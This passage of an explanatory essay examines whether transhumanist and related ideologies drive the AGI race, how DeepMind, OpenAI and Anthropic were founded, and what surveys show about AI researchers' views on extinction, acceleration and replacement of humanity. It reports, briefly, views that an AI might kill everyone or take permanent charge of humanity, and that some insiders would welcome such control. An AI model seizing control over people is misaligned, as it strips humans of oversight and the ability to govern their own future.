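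Work also seems to benefit people in ways beyond pay and respect. In an experiment published in 2022, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to three groups. One group did paid work, another received the same amount of money without working, and the third served as a comparison. The people who worked had substantially better psychological well-being than those who only received the money, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay. Refugee camps offer very little else to do, so the benefit may have come largely from having any organised activity at all.

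Paid employment may not be the only source of purpose. *Deep Utopia* lists many activities people could pursue for their own sake, and *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* suggests that people living on capital or benefits could still work if they enjoyed the structure and purpose of a job. In its model, a planner maximising total well-being would phase out work as machines improved, starting with people who produced little and disliked their jobs, which is the reverse of welfare rules that push the least productive people into work. The model leaves open who would organise activities for people who are bad at organising their own.

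The Gulf states haven't shown that a whole population can live happily without working. Most Kuwaiti and Qatari citizens with jobs work for their governments, which use public employment to share out oil and gas income. Barnard thinks even this arrangement has left Kuwaitis "deskilled", but he offers no measurements.

A better test would be to pay everyone in a town enough to live on for life and follow them for decades, including the children who grew up there without expecting to work. If those children were as content in adulthood as their working parents had been, there would be much less reason to fear that people need jobs to have a purpose. If they were miserable despite a secure income and no stigma, it would be hard to blame poverty or shame.

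## Do these ideologies drive the AI industry?

People are planning for life without wages largely because companies are trying to automate all work. The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that a set of beliefs about posthumans, immortality and space drives the attempt to build AGI. Others think the prospect of enormous profits would lead companies to behave in much the same way even if nobody in them had heard of transhumanism. Anyone who wants to change the industry's course needs to know which account is right, because arguments that change people's beliefs will not make a huge market less attractive.

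### Gebru and Torres's thesis

Gebru helped lead Google's research on the ethics of AI until 2020 and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for the site. They published the full argument in the journal First Monday in April 2024. The letters stand for seven ideologies:

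| Ideology | Central idea | Leading figure |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome their biological limits | Julian Huxley |
| Extropianism | The free-market transhumanism of the 1990s | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Superhuman AI is coming, and people should help to bring it about | Ray Kurzweil |
| Cosmism (modern) | People will merge with technology and spread through space | Ben Goertzel |
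| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, especially about big questions | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do the most good | William MacAskill |
| Longtermism | Improving the distant future is a key moral priority | Nick Bostrom |

Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that Gebru and Torres drew on leading figures' writings, reporting about the links between organisations, and histories of eugenics. They found that the same people keep appearing. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded the rationalist website LessWrong, had been active among the Extropians, and he later hired Goertzel. Bostrom's institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru and Torres also name eight current or former billionaires, including Musk, Thiel, Altman and Andreessen, who they say have together put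 tens of billions of dollars into the movement.

Gebru and Torres conclude that "TESCREAList ideologies drive the AGI race", though they accept that some people who work on AGI do not hold these views, or do not notice how close they are to people who do. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* makes a milder claim, that the framework behind "much of this goal" of building AGI comes from eugenics. Gebru and Torres have good evidence of who knew whom and who paid whom. To show that the beliefs drove the race, they would also need some idea of what the same companies would have done without those beliefs.

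Gebru and Torres have a practical objection to AGI that would apply even to a company that cared only about money. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry, but nobody can design a complete set of tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems with a defined purpose.

### The eugenics charge

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, whose followers wanted "fit" people to have more children and "unfit" people to have fewer or none. In the United States alone, state programmes sterilised more than 60,000 people. The second wave began in the 1990s, when biotechnology made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres put the TESCREAL ideologies in this second wave and argue that adherents share the first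 wave's prejudices and obsession with IQ.

Some of the evidence is solid. Huxley became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years after publishing his essay on transhumanism. In a 1996 message to the Extropian mailing list, Bostrom used a racial slur and wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised for the message in 2023.

However, transhumanism's descent from eugenics is a weak argument by itself. Galton also developed correlation and regression, which researchers now use to study racial discrimination. Transhumanism's other ancestors include the socialist scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal. Most transhumanists today want individuals to choose their own enhancements, whereas the worst eugenicists had the state operate on people against their will. The charge about present attitudes is more serious, because someone who ranks people by intelligence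 may care less about those near the bottom. But a few leaders' statements can't establish what thousands of other people think.

The charge also does little to explain the pursuit of AGI. A eugenicist who wanted cleverer children would more naturally fund genetics than data centres. Gebru and Torres see a common wish to create a superior being, but similar goals do not show that one led to the other. AI systems can also cause unequal harm without prejudiced makers. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7 per cent of the time and lighter-skinned men no more than 0.8 per cent of the time. Carelessness about whose faces were in the data could produce that result.

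### Do the seven belong together?

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan accepts that the label picks out some shared assumptions. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree on almost everything about AI, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligence descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and equal laws.

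Brennan objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a debate as a creed shared by everyone in it. An effective altruist may fear advanced AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely because he expects superintelligence to kill everyone, while Andreessen regards any delay as deadly. The quarrel is so bitter that after someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's gate in April 2026, Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult", and Yudkowsky, who denounced the attack, put some of the blame on accelerationists.

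Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) quotes Torres's reply that "family disputes can be vicious" among people who share nearly everything else. Torres thinks the two camps differ mainly over timing and want the same civilisation spread across many galaxies. Brennan told the same reporter that Andreessen expects AI to change the world only about as much as the internet did, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that he expects a very strange future. If the later description is right, Andreessen and Yudkowsky have even less in common than Brennan first suggested.

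Yudkowsky would close the AI laboratories and Andreessen would speed them up, so knowing that someone is a "TESCREAList" doesn't tell you whether they will try to build AGI. Brennan thinks people's views on AI depend mostly on their factual beliefs. Someone who expects AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will worry about it whether or not they are a longtermist.

James Hughes, the democratic transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, go further in an essay on "the attack on TESCREAL", calling the idea a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. They returned to the subject in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), where they also discussed an alternative to "bourgeois futurism". Hughes himself is a good counterexample, since most Extropians would have hated his plans for regulation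 and a basic income. But "conspiracy theory" is unfair to Gebru and Torres, who rely largely on published statements and don't allege a secret plan.

These replies show that shared origins do not prove shared aims, but the ideologies may still have had an effect, because people can help start something they oppose.

### How believers helped to start DeepMind and OpenAI

Yudkowsky helped the founders of DeepMind find their first major backer. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who had met at University College London, wanted to start a company to build AGI, but few investors took the idea seriously. Legg had once worked for Goertzel and had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines. That August both men spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky had founded with Kurzweil and Thiel. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, and Hassabis drew him into a conversation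 about chess at a party. Thiel's firm then invested £1.4 million in DeepMind.

This is the best evidence for Gebru and Torres's thesis. People interested in the singularity organised the conference, made the introduction and supplied the money, when AGI had no customers. Without them, DeepMind might have started later or not at all.

Other investors would probably have arrived before long. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto built a program that recognised objects in photographs far better than its rivals. That December Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind bid for their three-person company, and Google won with $44 million. Thiel's money may therefore have brought forward corporate investment in advanced AI by only a few years. Google's motives were not purely commercial, though. When it bought DeepMind in 2014 for about £400 million,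 its chief executive was Larry Page, whose hopes for digital minds had alarmed Musk.

The purchase helped bring about OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk, in an email later made public through a lawsuit, that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI. He thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk feared Google too, and that December they helped found OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory. Altman has since said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start it. Altman may have been teasing, because Yudkowsky thinks nobody should build what OpenAI is building, but Yudkowsky's warnings did help persuade people in Altman's circle that AGI was possible and important.

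Worrying about Google building AGI required believing that AGI was possible. But believing that AGI is possible, and dangerous in the wrong hands, is different from wanting posthumans to settle the galaxy. Altman seems to hold both views. Religion News Service quotes his prediction that people will be "the first species ever to design our own descendants". However, the first view is enough to explain the email to Musk.

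Effective altruists played a similar part at Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it took too little care over safety. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and is on Gebru and Torres's list of billionaires, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in 2021. A year later, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX supplied most of a further $580 million. Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company". Yet Amazon, which is not known for effective altruism, had committed $8 billion to the company by the end of 2024, more than ten times as much as those two rounds combined. Despite having funded Anthropic, Tallinn signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

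### Profit, rivals and scientific ambition

Researchers wanted to build general intelligence long before the Extropians met. In 1955, the field's founders proposed that any feature of intelligence can "be so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it", as quoted in IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*. In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that people adopted the term "AGI" because they wanted "to get back to that original goal" after years of research on narrow tasks such as chess.

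Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2007, at Legg's suggestion. Torres can rightly point out that both men belonged to singularity circles, and Mitchell that they were reviving an old scientific aim. Legg could have wanted to solve a great problem and also expected the solution to transform humanity, and his career would look the same whichever motive was stronger.

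The profit motive is easier to measure. When Mechanize launched in 2025, it estimated that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year. A company that could charge 1 per cent of that for doing their work would take in $600 billion a year. Profit can also explain why companies want one general system rather than many specialised ones, even if their investors have no opinion about the singularity. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train and is useful in ten industries. That comes to $100 million per industry, which is cheaper than training a separate $200 million model for each.

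Competition pushes companies to hurry. Suppose two companies would each earn $50 billion by developing AI carefully. If only one hurries, it earns $80 billion and the other earns $10 billion. If both hurry, accidents and price cuts leave each with $30 billion. Each company earns more by hurrying whatever the other does ($80 billion instead of $50 billion, or $30 billion instead of $10 billion), even though both would earn more if both were careful than if both hurried.

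Google's behaviour largely fits this example. It had owned DeepMind for almost nine years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had built its own chatbot but had not released it to the public, partly because it worried about mistakes. It released a chatbot four months after ChatGPT, and soon afterwards merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. These moves followed the arrival of a rival rather than a sudden change in its staff's beliefs.

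Executives evidently don't have to be excited about AGI to fund the race to develop AI. In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about how far the company was behind Google in AI. The next month Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. In 2025 Nadella dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Microsoft was planning to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year.

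The profit motive explains DeepMind's first decade less well. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. A patient investor might accept such losses in the hope of a much larger return, but someone who thought solving intelligence mattered more than money might accept them too.

Rivalry with China cannot explain why people founded DeepMind in 2010 or OpenAI in 2015, because few American politicians were worried about Chinese AI then. The rivalry became important later. In May 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world's best Go player at a match in China, and two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". The singularity enthusiasts who helped DeepMind may therefore have contributed to a national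 rivalry that no longer depends on them.

The founding of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, suggests that people can now join the race to build AGI for reasons other than these ideologies. Liang Wenfeng, a hedge-fund manager, started the company in 2023 to pursue AGI, and has said that curiosity drew him to it more than commercial gain. He had no known ties to the Extropians or to Thiel. But he may have borrowed the goal from American laboratories, so his example can't prove that the race would have begun without the Extropians and Thiel.

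### What executives write about AI

Executives' own writings are another possible guide to what moves them. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) looked for excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems, which the paper calls the "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine". This is broader than TESCREAL, since someone can trust technology too much without wanting to live for ever. Pérez-Urbina identified 19 people with power over how companies fund and build AI. They were the heads and technology chiefs of leading AI companies and of Nvidia, partners at venture capital firms that had backed OpenAI or Anthropic, and Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The study covers two texts each by the seven who had written most on the subject (Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja), published between 2017 and 2025.

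Pérez-Urbina coded the texts sentence by sentence, counted each code per thousand words, and gave some codes double weight. Two scores follow from the weighted totals:

adherence = score for the doctrine − score against it

balance = smaller of the two scores ÷ their sum

A text that scores 10 for the doctrine and 5 against it has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third. Balance ranges from 0 for a purely one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly divided one.

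The typical text moderately favoured the doctrine, but the seven writers differed widely. Andreessen's two texts were among the most one-sided in its favour, while a 2023 speech by Amodei was strongly against it. Ten of the 14 texts both promised a near-utopia and claimed that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. Every text except Andreessen's manifesto acknowledged risks, but all 13 went on to justify them, play them down or propose more technology as the remedy.

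Five of the seven writers became more favourable to the doctrine between their first text and their second. Pichai, the head of Google, was slightly against it in 2020, when he wrote about safety and fairness, and strongly for it in 2025, when he wanted policy to avoid "stymying innovation". The overall shift could be a real trend, but with only seven writers it could also be chance. If each had been equally likely to move either way, at least five would have become more favourable about 23 per cent of the time.

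Some of the coding rules also bias the scores. A text scores higher for the doctrine when its writer mentions someone else's criticism or argues that a concern is mistaken, even if the argument is correct. Calling trust in technology "excessive" already assumes an answer about how much technology can do. The study is more convincing as a description of how executives write than as a measure of how wrong they are.

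Pérez-Urbina warns that the scores do not measure anyone's beliefs, because executives adapt what they write to the audience and the occasion. Altman might promise "shared prosperity to an unimaginable degree" because he expects it, because it attracts investors and staff, or for both reasons, and readers cannot tell which from the sentence alone. The sample also leaves out Musk and Hassabis, who had published nothing suitable. Pérez-Urbina attributes the change in tone after ChatGPT to technical breakthroughs, commercial competition, rivalry with China and a reaction against earlier warnings about safety. That explanation fits Pichai well, since an ideology from the 1990s cannot easily account for a change in his tone between 2020 and 2025.

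### Telling belief from self-interest

People's private choices are better evidence of what they believe than their public statements. Altman has signed up to have his brain preserved and has invested tens of millions of dollars in longevity research, neither of which helps OpenAI sell its products. He is probably sincere about extending and transforming human life. But those beliefs need not determine how he runs the company, and he may run it for the same reasons as someone who doesn't share them.

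It is easiest to tell whether a company is acting from belief or self-interest when the two would lead to different actions. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Someone who mainly wanted humanity to have safe AGI would keep that promise, while someone who mainly wanted OpenAI's shares to rise would look for a reason to break it. The companies' support in 2026 for a slower pace was harder to interpret because either motive could explain it. If a company slowed down alone and lost customers, that would be much clearer evidence of belief.

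Internal documents can be useful evidence, particularly those their writers never expected to become public. Altman's email shows concern about who would control AGI, and Scott's shows fear of falling behind a competitor. Gebru and Torres's thesis would look weaker if courts released many more such records and they seldom mentioned posthumans or the distant future. It would look much stronger if directors approved unprofitable projects to bring the singularity closer.

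A collapse in AI investment would also distinguish people who want AGI for its own sake from companies that want it for profit. Those people would probably keep working on it, as Goertzel and Yudkowsky did in the early 2000s with little money and hardly any prospect of customers, while the companies would turn to products that make money sooner.

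## How many people in AI hold these views?

Altman's private choices are good evidence of what he believes, but he is one of several hundred thousand people who work on AI. Social scientists and AI researchers have surveyed thousands of the others. None of the main surveys included a question about transhumanism or about whether AI should replace humanity, so they can't show how many people hold either view. They do cover how fast AI should develop, whether AGI is inevitable and how likely AI is to end in disaster, and the answers give some idea of how common the two views could be.

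### A very large survey with few replies

The largest survey appears to be *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), by five researchers at University College London (UCL). In June 2024 they emailed a random selection of 99,516 of the 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to a popular online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. Recipients started 7,595 surveys, which gives the published response rate of 7.6 per cent. After excluding unfinished surveys and those without a consent form, the researchers analysed 4,260, or 4.3 per cent of the number invited.

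With that many answers, random error is only about 1.5 percentage points on a question that splits people evenly. But a big sample doesn't help if the people who reply differ from those who don't. Suppose 10 per cent of researchers hold some view but are half as likely as their colleagues to respond. Only about 5 per cent of respondents would then hold it. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who like such questions were probably more willing to answer them.

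The survey also drew mostly on academics. Of the respondents, 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations and 71 per cent had a PhD. The remaining 23 per cent, about 980 people, included government employees and staff of all kinds of companies, so the survey can't isolate the opinions of people at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The questions were only in English, and just 8 per cent of those who named a country worked in China. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) adds that respondents answered before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before replying.

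The researchers surveyed were much more positive about AI than the public. Among them, 87 per cent thought its benefits outweighed or matched its risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57 and 28 per cent. More than a third of the British respondents did not think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than one in a hundred researchers.

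Fifty-one per cent agreed that AGI was inevitable, 24 per cent disagreed and 25 per cent chose neither. O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left the term undefined, so some people may have had in mind a very good assistant and others a machine more intelligent than any human. Those who called AGI inevitable were significantly more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. But researchers who agree with Richard Sutton's forecast don't necessarily share his pride in it. About 5 per cent of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or the control of AI as their greatest worry, against 1 per cent of those who thought it wasn't.

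### Why a greatest worry is a poor guide to belief

The figures on worry come from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse and misinformation. The effect on jobs came fourth, at 7.1 per cent, or about 260 people. One of them feared "massive unemployment, as this time there may be no way out". People working in companies mentioned jobs slightly more often than academics did. Existential risk, the danger that AI causes a catastrophe humanity can't recover from, was the greatest worry of 3.4 per cent, or about 130 people. The paper's abstract rounds this to 3 per cent.

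O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, as a normal technology. They are right that extinction is not what researchers mention first. But each person was asked to name only one thing, so a low share for one answer doesn't mean that everyone else rejects it. A researcher might think AI has a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity and still worry more about the propaganda she already sees every day. Similarly, some of the 93 per cent who did not mention jobs may still expect people to lose them.

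The share also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They used 51 categories, with separate ones for the alignment and control of AI (4.0 per cent), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0 per cent), general fears about safety (1.6 per cent) and the loss of human agency or meaning (1.0 per cent). Adding these to existential risk gives 12 per cent, which is more than malicious use, but a combined category would be somewhat smaller because one answer could go into as many as three categories.

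A question about worries is even less useful for finding successionists, because someone who would be content for AI to replace humanity has no reason to list that as a worry. The same goes for accelerationists, though 1 per cent of respondents did say they worried most about AI progress slowing down or stalling.

### Asking for probabilities

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group particularly interested in existential risk, asked AI researchers how likely they thought various outcomes were. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 738 people in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, all of whom had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median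 estimate was 5 per cent on the most general version of the question.

This can be consistent with UCL's 3 per cent, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent thinks it very probably won't happen, and may well name something else as their greatest worry. In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would be more likely to have good effects than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad result.

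Critics think AI Impacts' survey questions suggested the idea of extinction to respondents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the group framed its questions, and reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as fortune-tellers and hides how unsure they are. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of its extinction question, and that the median answer to each was 5 or 10 per cent.

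This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one particular phrase. But all three versions mention extinction, so they can't show what people would have said unprompted. The UCL question avoids that problem but misses people for whom extinction is a serious second worry. The most reasonable reading of the two surveys is that many AI researchers consider extinction possible when asked about it, but few think of it first.

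AI Impacts took some care to avoid a biased sample in an earlier survey. According to *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017), the invitations mentioned only "progress in the field" and offered payment, so people could not decide whether to take part based on their views about extinction. Even so, 355 people responded and nearly four times as many did not.

AI researchers' forecasts about work depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. They asked another group the same question about every occupation, and the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of almost 70 years. The same survey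 can therefore be cited to support either early or late full automation.

The survey also asked 1,345 people how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information worried them most, with 86 per cent calling it a substantial or extreme concern. When the scenarios were ranked by how many people chose "extreme concern", the one in which near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless came ninth, and the one in which it leaves people struggling to find meaning came last. Still, more than 30 per cent of respondents thought each of these two deserved substantial or extreme concern.

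This survey's scale for long-run outcomes ran from "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example, to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. It had no option for successionists, who consider human extinction acceptable as long as better minds follow.

### How many want to go faster

Support for acceleration is easier to measure. Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future:

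| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5 per cent |
| Somewhat slower | 30 per cent |
| The current rate | 27 per cent |
| Somewhat faster | 23 per cent |
| Much faster | 16 per cent |

The 16 per cent who chose "much faster" are the most likely to sympathise with effective accelerationism, but most of them probably don't belong to it. A person can want faster progress to cure diseases without having any opinion about entropy or the will of the universe. It would also be wrong to count the 35 per cent who preferred slower progress as opponents of AI, because only a few of them wanted it much slower.

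Opinion may have moved since then. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys don't show how much opinion has changed, because being most optimistic about slower progress is different from favouring a slowdown. But a majority for slowing or stopping would mean that Andreessen's view that any delay causes deaths is now well outside the mainstream of the field.

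Other surveys suggest that researchers like the big laboratories' products more than their aims. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, which surveyed 475 members. Only 23 per cent put pursuing AGI directly ahead of designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. About three quarters also thought that scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce AGI, so some may have rejected the goal because they considered it out of reach. That reason is much weaker now that AI has begun to help build its own successors.

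Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how they rated AI's risks and benefits. The biggest group, 41 per cent, rated both as high, about twice the share among the public. Only 21 per cent were simply positive. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 American AI experts, 39 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 64 per cent of American adults. Both groups wanted more regulation.

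Anthropic is unusual in having published a survey of its own employees. *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) reports that 91 per cent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults, although the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. These figures don't show whether the staff want AI to replace people.

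| Survey | Who answered | When | What it covered | One result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, first wave | 738 authors at two leading conferences | June to August 2022 | Chance of an extremely bad outcome | 48 per cent put it at 10 per cent or more |
| Grace and colleagues, second wave | 2,778 authors in six leading venues | October 2023 | The same | 38 per cent put it at 10 per cent or more |
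| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers in 92 countries | June and July 2024 | Whether AGI is inevitable | 51 per cent agreed |
| Pew | 1,013 American AI experts | August to October 2024 | Whether AI will mean fewer jobs | 39 per cent expected fewer |
| AAAI panel | 475 members | Published in 2025 | Whether to put AGI first | 23 per cent would |
| Bao and colleagues | 2,352 AI scientists | Published in 2025 | Risks and benefits | 41 per cent rated both as high |
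| Anthropic | Its own staff | August 2026 | Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91 per cent expected it |

### Founders and the very rich

Founders differ politically from researchers, who seldom own the companies that use their work. David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 American technology founders and executives in a study published in 2019. Most supported higher taxes on the rich and programmes for the poor, as Democrats tend to, but opposed government regulation, especially of how companies hire and fire. Few other wealthy Americans combined these opinions. The study also found signs of the same outlook among computer science students at Stanford, who had no company to protect, so self-interest is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

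Altman's 2021 plan fits this pattern closely, but Thiel's complaint about welfare beneficiaries doesn't. The study is evidence against the idea that founders typically want to leave displaced workers without help, but it gives some support to critics who say founders resist rules on what they build and how they treat employees. The study dates from the first months of the first Trump administration, and several prominent investors, including Andreessen, have since moved to the right.

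Hilke Brockmann, Wiebke Drews and John Torpey studied an even smaller group in 2021, the hundred richest people in technology according to Forbes. Billionaires rarely fill in questionnaires, so the researchers used software to analyse the language of their tweets and their charities' websites. The tweets expressed a more meritocratic outlook than those of ordinary American users, and a contradictory attitude to democracy. The billionaires often promised to make the world a better place, but no more often than rich people from other industries.

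Techno-elitists believe in merit, but so do many teachers, athletes and people who have passed hard exams, most of whom would be horrified by Yarvin's idea of sealing people in cells. Counting words in tweets, some of which publicists probably wrote, can't distinguish techno-elitism from an ordinary belief in merit. Neither study estimates how many founders want to be free of democratic control.

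### The "5 to 10 per cent" who would accept replacement

In online arguments about succession, some people claim that 5 to 10 per cent of people developing AI would find it acceptable for AI to supplant humanity. A commenter on the Astral Codex Ten post *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) used this figure when asking why others were not angry at those developers. The comment gave no source, and the post contains no such figure.

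Later that year, an AI safety researcher gave a similar estimate with a clearer origin. The researcher wrote that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, seemed comfortable with causing human extinction to achieve other goals. The estimate came from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom said without being asked that humanity probably did not deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

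Hundreds of frank conversations provide some evidence, particularly on a subject that people might avoid in public. But the colleagues were not a random sample, and someone known for worrying about extinction will hear more opinions about it than most people do. The estimate also relies on memory, and people remember a colleague who is indifferent to human extinction much better than one who changes the subject. Its range is also very wide. One per cent of the 165,226 authors on the UCL list would be about 1,650 people, and 10 per cent would be about 16,500.

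The researcher also defined the group broadly, including people who regard AI systems as humanity's children, people who think humans are too harmful to deserve a future, and people so absorbed in their own goals that they don't much care what happens to everybody else. Only some of these people want AI to replace humans, and the last group's indifference to others is different from the views of Sutton and Faggella.

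A proper survey would need carefully worded questions, because two people with the same views could give opposite answers if they pictured different futures. *Should The Future Be Human?* describes one future in which replacement by AI could be acceptable and one in which it would not be. In the first, AIs with hopes, art and political squabbles settle the galaxy and remember their human forebears fondly. In the second, a machine with no inner life kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. The essay treats replacement as most acceptable if the AIs don't impose it by force.

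A survey could also go wrong by ignoring the difference between AI systems and posthumans, which Torres insists on. Many people reject successionism but want posthumans to take over, and a survey that asked only about independent AI would count them as defenders of humanity. It would have to ask separately about altered humans, and about whether people who preferred to stay as they are could do so. It would also have to distinguish people who want humans to be replaced from those who only expect it.

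### What insiders say in private

In the autumn of 2026, several people in the AI industry described what their colleagues believed. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and explained why in a series of posts. In *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, Solnit (2026) quotes his claim that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon added that many executives and senior researchers speak moderately to the press, but said, "I hear the same people express fear privately."

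Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects warnings from nine experts and credits Coxon with prompting people at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI to speak up. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that a safety researcher at Anthropic put the probability of that happening within ten years above 10 per cent. Similar estimates were already common in the AI Impacts survey three years earlier, where more than a third of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance, though without a ten-year limit.

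Solnit noticed that some people dismissed Coxon's resignation as a publicity stunt, reasoning that calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful. Coxon says that public statements understate the fear. Companies have a motive to exaggerate the danger, which may impress investors, but also to play it down, since it may bring regulation. Jasmine Sun's informal interviews offer some support for Coxon, because people became more cheerful once she switched on the microphone. Coxon's departure also offers some support, since most people wouldn't leave their job for a marketing campaign.

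Coxon's testimony is not evidence that successionism is common, because fearing extinction is nearly the opposite of wanting it. Teslo wrote *Handing over humanity* three weeks after moving to San Francisco. Teslo had overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place, but judged that this was not a popular position and that most people wanted humanity to survive. Teslo far more often met people who hoped that a benevolent AI would take permanent charge of a human race that lived on in comfort.

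If that impression is right, many more people accept loss of control than accept replacement, at least in Teslo's circles. The surveys can't confirm this because they combine the two outcomes. AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a respondent who dreaded extinction but looked forward to a gentle form of disempowerment had to give one number for both.

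Some insiders are just as matter-of-fact about work. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes an interview with Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic and expects nearly everyone to become permanently unemployable and dependent on welfare. He agreed that people should be angry with him and everyone else developing AI, but he did not expect to face that anger himself: "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people." Lin was predicting mass unemployment, and nothing in these remarks suggests that he wants it.

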